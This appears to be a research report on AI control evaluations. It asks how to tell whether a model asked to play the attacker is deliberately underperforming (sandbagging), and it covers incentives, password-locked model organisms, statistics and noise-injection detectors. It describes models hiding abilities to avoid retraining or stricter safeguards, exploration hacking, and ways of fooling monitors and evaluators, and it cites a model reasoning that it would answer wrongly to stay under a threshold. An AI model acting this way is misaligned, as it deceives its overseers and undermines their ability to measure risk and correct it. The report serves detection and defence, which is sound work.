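# Detecting deliberate underperformance when an AI model is asked to play the attacker

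## Why a model might hold back when asked to attack

AI control is a branch of AI safety research on how developers can get useful work from an AI system they do not trust. They surround the system with safeguards designed to hold even if it tries to defeat them, such as monitors that check its outputs and restrictions on what it can access. To test these safeguards, developers run a control evaluation. In a simulated setting, they tell a model to act as a hostile AI and ask for its strongest attack policy, which is the strategy it follows in that role. They then test the safeguards against that policy. If the best attack rarely gets through, they reason that a real one should do no better, so they treat the result as a bound on the danger.

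*Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to building structured arguments for the safety of AI systems, describes a control argument as one that assumes the systems will pursue their best strategy for causing an unacceptable outcome and claims that they would still fail. Testing that claim requires someone to find the best strategy. In the test that Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes, a team of people controls every untrusted model in the scenario and tries to get something harmful past the safeguards. With a coding assistant, for example, the attackers might try to plant a flaw in the assistant's code while the defenders try to spot it. The test is only as good as those people are at attacking. Once a model might be better at it than they are, they need the model's own ideas, and the quality of the test depends on whether the model offers its best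 ones.

### The incentive

Redwood Research's 2025 analysis, *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, gives a reason for holding back that applies to schemers, models that appear well behaved in training but have aims of their own that they mean to pursue later. A schemer gains when its testers underrate its ability to attack. If it produces a strong attack, the estimate of its abilities could cross a risk threshold, and the developer would scrutinize it more closely or decline to deploy it. If it produces a weak attack, the developer concludes that modest safeguards are enough, and the model later faces those safeguards with an ability that nobody has measured.

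The argument works because developers do use such estimates. Bloom and Cooney explain in *White Box Control at UK AISI*, a research update from the UK AI Security Institute, that developers try to learn what their systems can do in order to decide which protections to put in place, and that an underestimate can leave them with too few. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) add that a model might also want to avoid retraining. A model that cares about its present aims has a particular reason to avoid it, since retraining could change those aims.

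*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) models this incentive as a formal decision problem. An agent pursues its own objectives while working through a sequence of tasks that measure its dangerous abilities. If its cumulative performance passes a safety threshold, the evaluators judge it too dangerous and withdraw or retrain it. Each success brings the agent closer to that threshold, so the more it stands to gain after the test, the more sense it makes to fail some tasks on purpose.

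This concern applies only to a model whose aims reach beyond the test and which recognises that the result bears on its own future. The model must also fail convincingly, which Bloom and Jordan Taylor, in a later part of the UK AI Security Institute's update, take to mean falling short by a plausible amount, consistently over repeated runs. A model that aims only for high scores has the opposite incentive. *Red vs Blue, but for Evals*, an essay on adversarial testing, argues that this better describes misalignment in current models, which are more inclined to oversell their work, though its author worries that the incentive may reverse as models plan over longer periods. The concern is mostly about what a future scheming model would do, and the Institute found no evidence of sandbagging when it searched its own past test runs.

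Training also works against holding back. Redwood Research points out that most worries about misaligned AI assume that training makes models do well by the developer's measures, so anyone who fears deliberate failure has to explain why training would not remove it. One partial explanation is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids good actions during reinforcement learning so that training never rewards them.

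Failure seems less likely to be questioned on attack tasks than on most others. People who ask a model for software will complain if it is bad, but a bad attack is good news for the developer, and people seldom investigate good news very hard. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the safety documentation that Anthropic published with that model, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he would be "very skeptical" of a model's failure on a sabotage test, since the model has an incentive to fail, and that he would plan as though future models were capable of sabotage.

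### What a shortfall costs

A modest shortfall can greatly mislead a developer. Suppose, for illustration, that a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts during the evaluation but could succeed in 10%. If every attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Over 20 attempts, that chance is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%, at the rate the testers saw, and 1 − 0.90^20, or 88%, at the rate the model could reach.

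| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at 2% per attempt | Chance of at least one success at 10% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% |
| 20 | 33% | 88% |
| 50 | 64% | 99% |

A developer who accepts a 10% chance of a successful attack would conclude from the 2% figure that five opportunities are acceptable, but the true risk over those five is 41%.

The attempts may not be independent. If the safeguards have a single hole that the model either knows about or doesn't, repeated attempts add little to its chance of success. A failed attempt may also expose the model and end the series. Suppose the safeguards catch half of all failed attempts, and the developer withdraws the model the first time this happens. The chance that an attack succeeds before then is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/2), or about 4% at the observed rate and 18% at the true one. Both are much lower than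 the earlier figures, which is a good argument for safeguards that catch failures, but the developer still underestimates the danger by a factor of more than four.

### Holding back, and testing badly

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by a model on a test of what it can do. Experiments have not always shown that the underperformance was deliberate on the model's part. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with the old attempts to teach apes language, traces the term to a paper whose experimenters instructed a model to give a wrong answer wherever a right one might provide dangerous information. The model complied, which showed that it could hide knowledge on request, but the intent came from the experimenters. The incentive argument is about a model that forms that intent itself.

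A model can also end up hiding an ability without scheming to do so. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, suggest that careless training could cause this. A developer might try to delete a dangerous ability but only suppress it, or might train a model to stop refusing requests and end up with one that complies but performs badly. The second possibility looks especially relevant to attack tasks, which ask for the kind of conduct that safety training discourages. This is an inference, though, because Taylor and colleagues used tests with clear correct answers, and they warn that sandbagging may be harder to detect on open-ended tasks.

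Under-elicitation occurs when a model unintentionally scores low because the testers did not draw out its ability, for example if their prompt was poor or the model lacked a tool it needed. Developers admit that this happens in tests of sabotage, the ones closest to this report's subject. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* says of three tests of Claude Opus 4's capacity for sabotage, "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities." It separately considers whether deception could have distorted the results. One of the tests measures whether a model can time rare harmful actions well. According to Mowshowitz, the later Claude Opus 4.6 was under-elicited on this test to a degree that undermined Anthropic's confidence in the result.

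The remedy for under-elicitation is elicitation, which covers any prompting, tooling or training meant to bring out a model's full ability. Taylor and colleagues define the term to include cases where the model underperformed because of sandbagging and cases where the cause was innocent. This definition is convenient for a developer who wants an accurate score, but it also means that successful elicitation does not reveal why the model underperformed.

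### Building a sandbagger on purpose

To test a sandbagging detector, researchers need models that they know are sandbagging. Nobody can pick these out from among ordinary models, so researchers train models to sandbag. Borrowing a term from biology, researchers use "model organism" to mean a model deliberately trained to show a behaviour so that they can test detectors on it.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the most common design, the password-locked model, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They fine-tuned language models (gave them further training on chosen examples) to show certain abilities only when a password appeared in the prompt, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Researchers can test the same model with the password to measure what it can do, and without it to measure what an unsuspecting tester would see. If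 the first score is well above the second, the model has kept the ability but is failing to show it without the password. Researchers call this independent knowledge of the model's abilities ground truth. They can then withhold the password, apply a detector or an elicitation method, and check the result against the ground truth.

A password-locked model underperforms as a sandbagging model would, but it need not have any aims, and it does not consider what its testers will do with the score. Taylor and colleagues caution that it may therefore be easier to elicit full performance from such models than from ones that sandbag because of goals they have developed or reasoning they carry out during the test. They are less sure which kind is easier to detect. A model that reasons its way to a bad answer might reveal this in its reasoning, or it might adapt to the investigators and become harder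 to catch. Jang and colleagues made their test models somewhat more realistic by fine-tuning reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, to follow explicit strategies for underperforming, though the researchers still chose the strategies.

### Catching it and curing it

A method that gets a sandbagging model to perform at its full ability may not help detect which models are sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues found that a small amount of training on correct demonstrations of a test always restored the performance of their sandbagging models, but it sometimes raised the scores of honest models as well, so a rise in the score was a poor guide to which models had been sandbagging.

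The asymmetry arises because false positives are a problem for detecting sandbagging but not for removing it. A detector can miss a sandbagger or wrongly flag an honest model, and its false-positive rate is the share of honest cases it flags. A developer who only wants to remove sandbagging does not need to tell the two apart. If training raises an honest model's score, it has corrected an under-elicited result and the developer knows more about what the model could already do, unless the training taught it a new ability.

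Researchers at Redwood Research doubt that investigators will obtain conclusive evidence of sandbagging, or that developers could do much that is useful with it, so they treat training as the main countermeasure. Researchers from the MATS programme, Redwood Research, Oxford and Anthropic have studied whether developers can train sandbagging away even when the evaluators are weaker than the model, as the news site The Decoder reports in *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models…*.

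For a control evaluation alone, removing the underperformance would be enough. A developer who has the model's best attack can set safeguards at the right strength without knowing whether an earlier, weaker attack was deliberately weak. But the training that worked for Taylor and colleagues used correct demonstrations, and the developer may not have a demonstration of a strong attack. In that case the developer still has to decide whether to believe the low score. Detection also matters beyond the test, because proof that a model deliberately underperformed on it would be a reason to distrust the model's other work.

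### Which team is which

The terms "red team" and "blue team" are confusing here because the roles differ between control evaluations and auditing games. In a control evaluation, the red team attacks and the blue team defends, so the people trying to elicit a strong attack policy from a model are on the red team. An auditing game is a blinded exercise in which investigators must tell which models have a hidden property planted by others. When the property is sandbagging, the red team builds the models that sandbag and the blue team tries to identify them.

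If the people eliciting an attack begin to suspect that their model is holding back, they are still the red team with respect to the safeguards, but they are now also investigating the model, as the blue team does in an auditing game. *Red vs Blue, but for Evals* recommends viewing all testing this way. The blue team proposes the evaluation and commits in advance to what it will do with each result, and the red team works out how an untrusted model could subvert that decision. When the evaluation tests ability, the red team's usual strategy is to sandbag.

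"Eliciting team" is a safer name for the people trying to obtain the strongest attack, because it applies whoever their opponent is. However, the opponent does affect how they should work. A red team that regards the model as its tool will take a weak attack as a sign that the safeguards are sound or that the prompt needs more work. An eliciting team that treats the model as a possible adversary also has to rule out that the model held back deliberately before it reports a number.

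## What cannot be known from a low score on an attack task

Suppose a team asks a model for its strongest attack, runs it fifty times against a set of safeguards and gets three successes. The model may be unable to attack any better, the team may have failed to draw out its full ability, or the model may have deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). The developer should keep the safeguards in the first case, test again with more effort in the second, and stop trusting the model in the third. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, lists sandbagging separately from poor elicitation as a way for elicitation to fail.

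### How far a failure should move a belief

A result favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this rule to tests that find nothing harmful. In one example, a red-team campaign elicits harmful behaviour 90% of the time from a dangerous model and 10% of the time from an acceptably safe one. A campaign that finds nothing is then nine times as likely with the safe model as with the dangerous one, and two such campaigns in a row are 81 times as likely.

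Kaur notes that the result is worth less if the model behaves differently when it infers that it is in a test. To extend the example, suppose there is a one-in-four chance that a dangerous model would hold back so well that campaigns succeed against it only as often as against a safe one. The chance of a clean campaign from a dangerous model then rises from 10% to 30% (three quarters of 10% plus one quarter of 90%), so a clean result raises the odds that the model is safe by a factor of 3 instead of 9. Running more campaigns barely helps, because a model that holds back in the first will presumably hold back in the others. After two clean campaigns the factor is 3.9, and it never passes 4 however many the team runs. If *s* is the chance that a dangerous model would pass itself off as a safe one, clean results cannot shift the odds by more than a factor of 1/*s*. To do better, the team needs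 evidence that lowers *s*, which a sandbagging detector is meant to supply.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that behaviour alone cannot rule out deliberate underperformance. An evaluator can judge only the differences it can perceive. A model that perceives at least as finely as its evaluator can work out which replies the evaluator would treat as alike, and can answer as a weaker model would. If the imitation is exact, no evaluator who sees only behaviour can detect it. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behavioural tests alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model cooperated. The proof concerns an idealised model that knows how its evaluator perceives. Real sandbaggers may imitate badly, and most detectors rely on such flaws.

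### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Under-elicitation should shrink as the team works harder to draw out the model's abilities. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory errors in software. With better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The size of that change is unusual, but *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute, cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

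A low score may also reflect a small token budget, which limits how many word fragments the model can read and write in each attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best current models succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take a skilled human roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they reach the same success rate on tasks that take roughly 14 hours. AISI therefore recommends plotting the score against the budget. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the model could do better with more tokens. If it has levelled off, a small budget is a less likely explanation, but the model may still be incapable, sandbagging, or in need of a better prompt or tool. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that some further improvement is always possible, so there is no clear point at which a team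 has done enough to elicit a model's abilities.

If sandbagging shows up at all, it should be as a score that changes with something unrelated to the task's difficulty. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) would treat a sudden improvement when the model believes nobody is evaluating it as strong evidence of sandbagging. It also predicts that random disturbance will gradually worsen an incapable model's performance but sometimes improve a sandbagging model's. For multiple-choice tests, *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows another possible sign from psychological tests for feigned impairment. Someone who does not know the answers should score about as well as a guesser, and scoring reliably worse takes knowledge of which answers to avoid. But when researchers told small language models to underperform, the models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct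 answers. The comparison also requires a known guessing rate, which attack tasks lack.

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* proposes a statistical test to distinguish sandbagging from incompetence using only the sequence of an agent's scores. This would suit outside testers who cannot inspect the AI, but the test relies on a simple formal model of how scores arise, and nobody has a comparable model for attack tasks.

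Nothing directly shows that a model is unable to carry out an attack, so a team has to infer inability by ruling out other explanations for the low score. The best evidence is probably that the model still fails after training on good demonstrations, though *Safety case template for frontier AI* warns that the demonstrations may not suit the model or that the training may not work.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that a failure sets no upper bound on a model's ability. The model may have deliberately failed at a task it can do. A success is much easier to interpret because, leaving aside luck and faulty scoring, it shows that the model can do the task and so sets a lower bound on its ability.

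### What makes attack tasks harder than benchmarks

Testers can check whether an attack got through, but not whether the model had a better one, whereas on a mathematics benchmark they know what a perfect score would be. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes the same difficulty with security review and other safety-critical work, where an overseer usually checks the result without access to ground truth. In an example from Redwood Research, a model might be able to produce a signal that would lead another AI model, serving as its monitor, to let an action pass. If the attack omits the signal, a tester who has never heard of it has no reason to think anything is missing.

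The score also depends on the defender. The same attack might succeed 40% of the time against a poor monitor and 2% against a good one, so if the score falls after a developer upgrades the monitor, either the monitor improved or the model became more reluctant. Kaur argues more generally that a harm rate depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule and the threat the testers have in mind, as well as on the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, similarly holds that a claim about ability that omits the elicitation set-up is only a claim about a testing configuration.

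Even rare successes may matter. An attack that works once in a thousand attempts has a 63% chance of working at least once in a thousand independent opportunities, and a widely used coding assistant could have that many in a day. Yet Kaur calculates that 520 independent trials would show no successes 59% of the time at that rate. To bring the chance of seeing no successes below 5%, a team would need 2,995 trials, or 299 if the true rate were 1%.

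Agent evaluations seldom include that many runs of each task. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of simulated cyberattacks, limits each task to two hours and reports success over three attempts. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of about $10 per run with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, a developer can afford 299 runs of one task, which would cost about $3,000, but 299 runs of each of 78 tasks would cost over $230,000. Shorter runs would cost less but could miss successes on the hardest tasks, since the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI acknowledges that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely.

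Human effort is harder to replicate. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial. An eliciting team that refines an attack policy over several weeks has also run only one. Fifty runs of the finished policy give a fair idea of how well it works, but they hardly show whether another team, starting from scratch, would have elicited a better one.

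Good demonstrations are scarce too. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* warns that training on them may be infeasible for messy, open-ended tasks, where perfect performance is hard to demonstrate. Barnett and Thiergart write of undiscovered kinds of attack, "We can't train on examples we don't have." Even an expert's demonstration may not suit the model. Redwood Research observes that a model might fail when it imitates human hackers but succeed if it divides the work in its own way.

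Finally, safety training teaches models to refuse attack tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), intergovernmental guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests that testers who want an upper bound on ability may need to adjust their prompts over successive runs to reduce refusals, though it does not cover red-team tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends testing models without safety measures that suppress their abilities. This removes many refusals, but a version without the safety training has different weights and may also differ in its willingness to hold back. Testers can at least count open refusals, but it is harder to classify a model that agrees and then makes a feeble attempt.

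### Three successes in fifty runs

The eliciting team from the start of this section saw a success rate of 6%, but luck could have produced that figure from a range of true rates. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared ways of calculating the range on 80,000 simulated sets of results, with between 3 and 100 items in each. The usual formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, produced intervals that missed the true rate too often. An alternative called the Wilson interval did well even on small sets, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends it for pass-or-fail results. If *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of runs, the 95% Wilson interval is

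(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For *p* = 0.06 and *n* = 50, this gives 9.1% plus or minus 7.1 percentage points, or about 2% to 16%. The usual formula would give −0.6% to 12.6%, which includes impossible negative success rates.

The difference between 2% and 16% is large in practice. If a developer accepts up to a 10% chance of at least one successful attack over five independent opportunities, a 2% success rate per opportunity would just meet that limit. At 16%, the chance would be 59%, about six times the limit.

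Even this range assumes that the runs are independent. If the fifty runs are ten attempts at each of five scenarios, results within a scenario will tend to be similar. With a modest correlation of 0.1, a standard correction that Kaur describes reduces the fifty runs to the equivalent of about 26 independent runs.

The interval does not account for the possibility that the model held back. If it did, the 2% end is still a cautious lower bound on what the model can do against this defender, but the 16% end is not an upper bound on its ability. It limits only how often the model would succeed if it kept behaving as it did in the test. A model that could succeed 60% of the time but aims for 6% would produce the same interval. Running the test 5,000 times would narrow the interval to between 5.4% and 6.7%, but the team still would not learn that the model could reach 60%.

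### Partial substitutes for ground truth

Since the team cannot know the best attack a model could make, it has to look for ground truth on related tasks.

Capture-the-flag exercises are the best substitute when attacks are hard to score. Their designers hide a string of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. The model proves that it broke in by reporting the string, so no judge has to decide how good the attack was. The designers know that a route exists, so a failure cannot mean that the task was impossible. AISI included one such set of exercises in its auditing game. But a model can still fail to find the flag on purpose, and these exercises typically have no defender watching for the intruder, so the model can use methods that would expose it immediately in a control evaluation.

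A team can score the component skills of an attack separately, such as finding flaws in code, predicting what a monitor will flag and keeping to a plan over many steps. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends this for tests in general. Suppose an attack needs four skills and the model has an 80% success rate on each. If the skills were independent and nothing else mattered, it should succeed about 41% of the time. A score of 2% on the whole task would then be a reason to suspect sandbagging, though poor elicitation or the difficulty of combining the skills could also explain it. Low component scores are less informative. They don't rule out sandbagging, because the model may be sandbagging on the component tests too. Barnett and Thiergart also warn that a model weak in some components might pick up what it lacks from the material in front of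 it while working.

Harmless tasks reveal more about intent than attack tasks do. In *Propensities Please* (2026), researchers gave models ordinary questions, then repeated the ones each model had answered correctly, adding a note that presented them as part of a fictional test of dangerous abilities. According to the note, models that scored too well would have their capacity for sabotage removed. Because each model had already answered its questions correctly, a large drop in its score under the note would suggest that it was holding back. Some drop would occur by chance, since a model that was right once may be wrong the next time, so a fair comparison would also repeat the questions without the note. The method measures how a model reacts to the note, not how well it can attack. Harmless tasks built like attacks, such as slipping an innocuous marker past a reviewer, could come closer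 to measuring that ability, though a model might try harder at them because they are harmless.

Human performance is the weakest substitute for ground truth about a model, but it helps in setting the token budget. AISI found that the compute an agent needs rises with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. It estimates that an expert would take about 20 hours to break into one of its simulated networks, and no model managed it with a limit below 30 million tokens, so a failure on a smaller budget would have meant little. But AISI calls human time an imperfect proxy for difficulty, and a model's abilities can exceed people's. A human red team that gets past the safeguards shows the developer that there is a hole, but if the team fails, the model might still find one.

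### What each detector needs

Detectors differ in how much of this missing information they need. In the table, a "score" is any measure of success, including whether an attack got through, while an "answer key" gives the correct response to each item. A trusted reference model is a weaker model that the testers believe to be honest. Probes are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception, and they also need labelled examples to learn from. The need for weight access is a practical obstacle for outside testers because, as AISI notes, they cannot always train the models they examine.

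| Detector | Score | Answer key | Weight access | Trusted reference model | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | No | No | No | Helpful | No |
| Looking for below-chance scores | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Checking consistency across wordings and difficulty levels | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Comparing with a weaker model | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Adding noise to the weights | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
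| Probing internal activity | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Training on demonstrations | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

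## Experiments that add noise to a model's weights

Adding random noise to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, is one way to look for sandbagging without an answer key, demonstrations or a trusted reference model. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) proposed the method in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, a paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference.

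These experiments are based on the idea that random changes to the weights should almost never make an honest model much better. A sandbagging model, however, has to suppress its ability, and noise might disrupt that suppression before it destroys the ability itself. If so, the model's score should rise as the noise increases, then collapse once the noise destroys the ability too.

### From noise to an improvement ratio

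Tice and colleagues add a random number to each weight, drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. The standard deviation of the distribution, σ, sets the strength of the noise. They raise σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, with fresh noise at every step, and stop there because their models became incoherent beyond that point. This produces 100 noised versions of the model, which all take the same test as the original. The improvement ratio is

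φ = *m* / *b*,

where *b* is the original model's score and *m* is the best score that any noised version achieves. A model that scores 30% without noise and at best 45% with it has a ratio of 1.5. Tice and colleagues run the sweep five times and keep the highest ratio, so the final figure depends on the best of 500 scores.

Testing many noise levels is worthwhile because a small amount of noise can have the opposite effect to a larger amount. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, an independent replication on a small Qwen model, reports that a little noise sometimes made the sandbagging model perform worse, while more of the same noise made it perform better.

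Tice and colleagues trained XGBoost, a classifier that combines small decision trees, to label a model as sandbagging or not from the ratio alone. On models left out of its training, it was right 96.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a linear classifier. With one sweep instead of five, XGBoost fell to 84.6% and the linear classifier scored 86.9%. XGBoost can set several cut-offs on the ratio, while a linear classifier can set only one. Extra cut-offs help only if the odds of sandbagging go up and down as the ratio grows. It is hard to see why they would, so the linear classifier's accuracy may be a better guide to how the method would perform elsewhere.

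### Models told, trained or given a reason to fail

In the simplest experiments, Tice and colleagues told models to do badly on tests. For example, they asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to get about three quarters of multiple-choice questions wrong, and the Phi-3 models to get the vast majority wrong. Adding noise raised the score in every pairing of model and test. They also told Llama-3-8B to keep its score below a set percentage, and noise improved the score by more than 10% whenever that limit was under 70%.

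They also tested two password-locked models, one on the GSM8K set of mathematics word problems and the other on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge.

The third setting was more realistic because nobody told the model to fail. The researchers asked Mistral Large (about 120 billion parameters) to do its best on 30 GSM8K problems, but first had it read a note from a developer. According to the note, if the model scored above 5% on arithmetic, the developers would not deploy it and would remove its knowledge of the subject. The model solved about two thirds of the problems, while two versions with noise added to their weights solved all 30. For comparison, the researchers repeated the experiment with a note in which the developers threatened the model for scoring badly.

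| Setting | Ratio when sandbagging | Ratio otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models told to fail | 1.18 to 10.29 | 1.00 to 1.14 |
| Llama-3.1-70B told to fail | 1.56 to 2.74 | 1.00 to 1.05 |
| Password-locked model, mathematics | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Password-locked model, hazardous knowledge | 3.12 | 1.01 |
| Mistral Large with a reason to fail | 1.515 | 1.075 |

The highest ratio, 10.29, came from a Phi-3 model on school science questions. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the model must have started below 10%, whereas guessing would get about 25%. A tester would have noticed that the original score was oddly low without adding any noise.

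The Mistral Large result is the most relevant to a real evaluation, but Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one run of the experiment and give no error bars. Luck is still an unlikely explanation for the perfect scores. If a model has a two-thirds chance on each problem, independently, it gets all 30 right about once in 190,000 attempts. Even among 500 noised versions, the chance of a perfect score would be only 0.3%. The bigger weakness is that the sandbagging was fragile and easy to spot. It disappeared when the researchers deleted a phrase about monitoring from the prompt, and anyone reading the transcripts would have caught it because the model wrote in its reasoning that it would answer wrongly to stay under the threshold.

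The replication on Qwen had a similar result. The model underperformed mostly by skipping its reasoning and guessing, and the accuracy of its noised versions closely tracked how often they skipped it. Noise may therefore have worked by getting the model to write out its steps again. A tester could also have checked for those steps by reading the model's answers.

### A weaker signal from models trained to imitate

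Taylor and colleagues, at AISI, later tried the method on two password-locked models that their red team had trained to sandbag on certain tests. The team added the noise slightly differently, so they first confirmed that the method worked on models told to fail, where the ratio was typically about 2. On the trained models, the mean ratio was 1.094 on tests where they sandbagged and 1.038 on tests where they did not.

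This difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.018), but the two groups overlapped heavily, with spreads of 0.116 and 0.076. If these are standard deviations and the ratios are normally distributed, a cut-off halfway between the means would catch about 60% of the sandbagging cases and wrongly flag about 36% of the others. A cut-off taken from the earlier experiments would do no better, because some of the honest models there had ratios as high as 1.14. Tice and colleagues suggested that the increases were distinctive enough to identify sandbagging without an honest model for comparison, but that looks doubtful for models like AISI's.

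One possible reason for the smaller effect is that imitation learned in training is spread through the same weights as the model's other skills, so noise strong enough to disrupt it might also damage those skills. By contrast, a model told to fail has to keep acting on an instruction, and a small disturbance may be enough to make it stop. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the password-locked models that Tice and colleagues tested had also learned to imitate weaker models, and their ratios were 3.12 and 5.00.

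The AISI models also had less room to improve. One of them scored 75% on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard without the password and 90% with it. Full recovery would therefore give a ratio of only 1.2, whereas the password-locked mathematics model must have started at 20% or lower to reach a ratio of 5. But on capture-the-flag exercises, the same AISI model scored 31% without the password and 58% with it, so full recovery would give a ratio of nearly 1.9. An average ratio of 1.094 suggests that noise often left much of the shortfall in place.

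Taylor and colleagues also compared each ratio with how much worse the model performed than the original model it was trained from. The two were strongly correlated (*r* = 0.74), and the trend was much the same with or without the password. They concluded that the method detects under-elicitation in general, so it can show that a model could do better on a test, but not whether the model meant to do badly.

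*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested a related method on a different kind of concealment, with no better results. Researchers trained models to keep secrets and then added noise to one layer's activations, the signals that pass through the model as it works. The altered answers did not significantly help auditors uncover the secrets.

### Honest models can improve too

The method also assumes that noise rarely helps an honest model. Gan and Isola (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *Neural Thickets*. They added random noise to the weights of ordinary language models and found many versions that did better on particular tasks. In one comparison on GSM8K, none of the 500 noised versions of the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) matched the original, while 64% of the noised versions of the largest (32 billion) matched or beat it. If that trend continues, the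 most capable models will produce the most false alarms.

Gan and Isola considered whether their models had been sandbagging and think they had not, mainly because noise also helped a base version of OLMo 3, whose training data and methods are public. Its score on competition mathematics problems rose from 31.3% to 59.3%. The higher score comes from a vote among the 50 best noised versions, so it is not directly comparable with an improvement ratio. For another model, however, they also report a substantial gain from the single best version.

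Some of these gains came from better formatting. On GSM8K, one Qwen model gained 19.0 percentage points because its noised versions put correct answers where the scoring program could find them, and another 12.3 points because they solved problems that the original had got wrong. The honest models in the experiments by Tice and colleagues mostly took tests that required a single-letter answer, so there may have been fewer formatting errors for noise to fix. Attack tasks leave plenty of room for such errors. A model that was trying its best but kept sending badly formed commands to its tools would score higher if noise happened to fix them.

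*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) questions whether the gains depend on changing the weights. Its experiments add noise only to the logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next word fragment, and then select and vote as before. On the competition problems, this raised an OLMo model's score from 63.3% to 81.3%, while noise in the weights raised it to 74.7%. A team that sees an improvement from adding noise to the weights could try the same comparison. If noise in the logits helps just as much, the improvement is poor evidence that something in the weights was suppressing the model's performance.

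Refusals are another likely source of false alarms on attack tasks, since noise might weaken safety training as well as sandbagging. None of these experiments tested that, but a team could count open refusals at each noise level and check whether the score rises only because refusals fall.

### The best of 500 scores

Even if noise has no effect, the improvement ratio will usually be above 1, because it compares one original score with the best of many noised ones. This matters little when the original score is high, but a great deal on attack tasks, where successes are rare.

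Suppose an honest model succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts, and this is its true rate. The team makes 500 noised versions and gives each 100 attempts. Suppose also that the noise leaves the success rate unchanged and that all attempts are independent. The number of successes for each version then follows a binomial distribution with *n* = 100 and *p* = 0.05. The chance that a given version gets 12 or more is about 0.43%, so the chance that at least one of the 500 does is

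1 − (1 − 0.0043)^500 ≈ 88%.

The chance that the best score is 13 or more is about 52%. The best score will average 12.7, a ratio of about 2.5. That is higher than 19 of the 24 ratios that Tice and colleagues report for sandbagging models, so an honest model that is bad at attacking would look more suspicious than most of them.

| Noised versions tested | Average best score out of 100 | Ratio to a baseline of 5 |
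|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 2.2 |
| 500 | 12.7 | 2.5 |

Chance also affects the baseline. A model with a true success rate of 5% gets three or fewer successes in 100 attempts about a quarter of the time. With three successes, the ratio is 12.7 divided by 3, or 4.2. The ratio is undefined if the model has no successes.

The independence assumption probably makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. If the 100 attempts cover easy and hard scenarios, the score will vary less from run to run. In the extreme case where the model always succeeds in five scenarios and always fails in the other 95, luck has no effect and the ratio is exactly 1. Strong noise also breaks many of the 500 versions, so fewer have a real chance of scoring high by luck. But as the table shows, the average best score is still 11.2 if only 100 versions keep working.

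By the same calculation, with 500 versions and 100 independent questions, chance alone would give a ratio of about 1.14 for a model that starts at 80% and about 1.55 for one that starts at 25%. A sandbagging model starts lower, so its ratio should be higher even if the noise doesn't affect its sandbagging. This effect cannot explain the largest published ratios or Mistral Large's perfect scores, but it might explain part of the smaller ratios, such as 1.45 for Llama-3-8B on a general-knowledge test, and part of the small difference that AISI found.

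### Checking whether a gain is real

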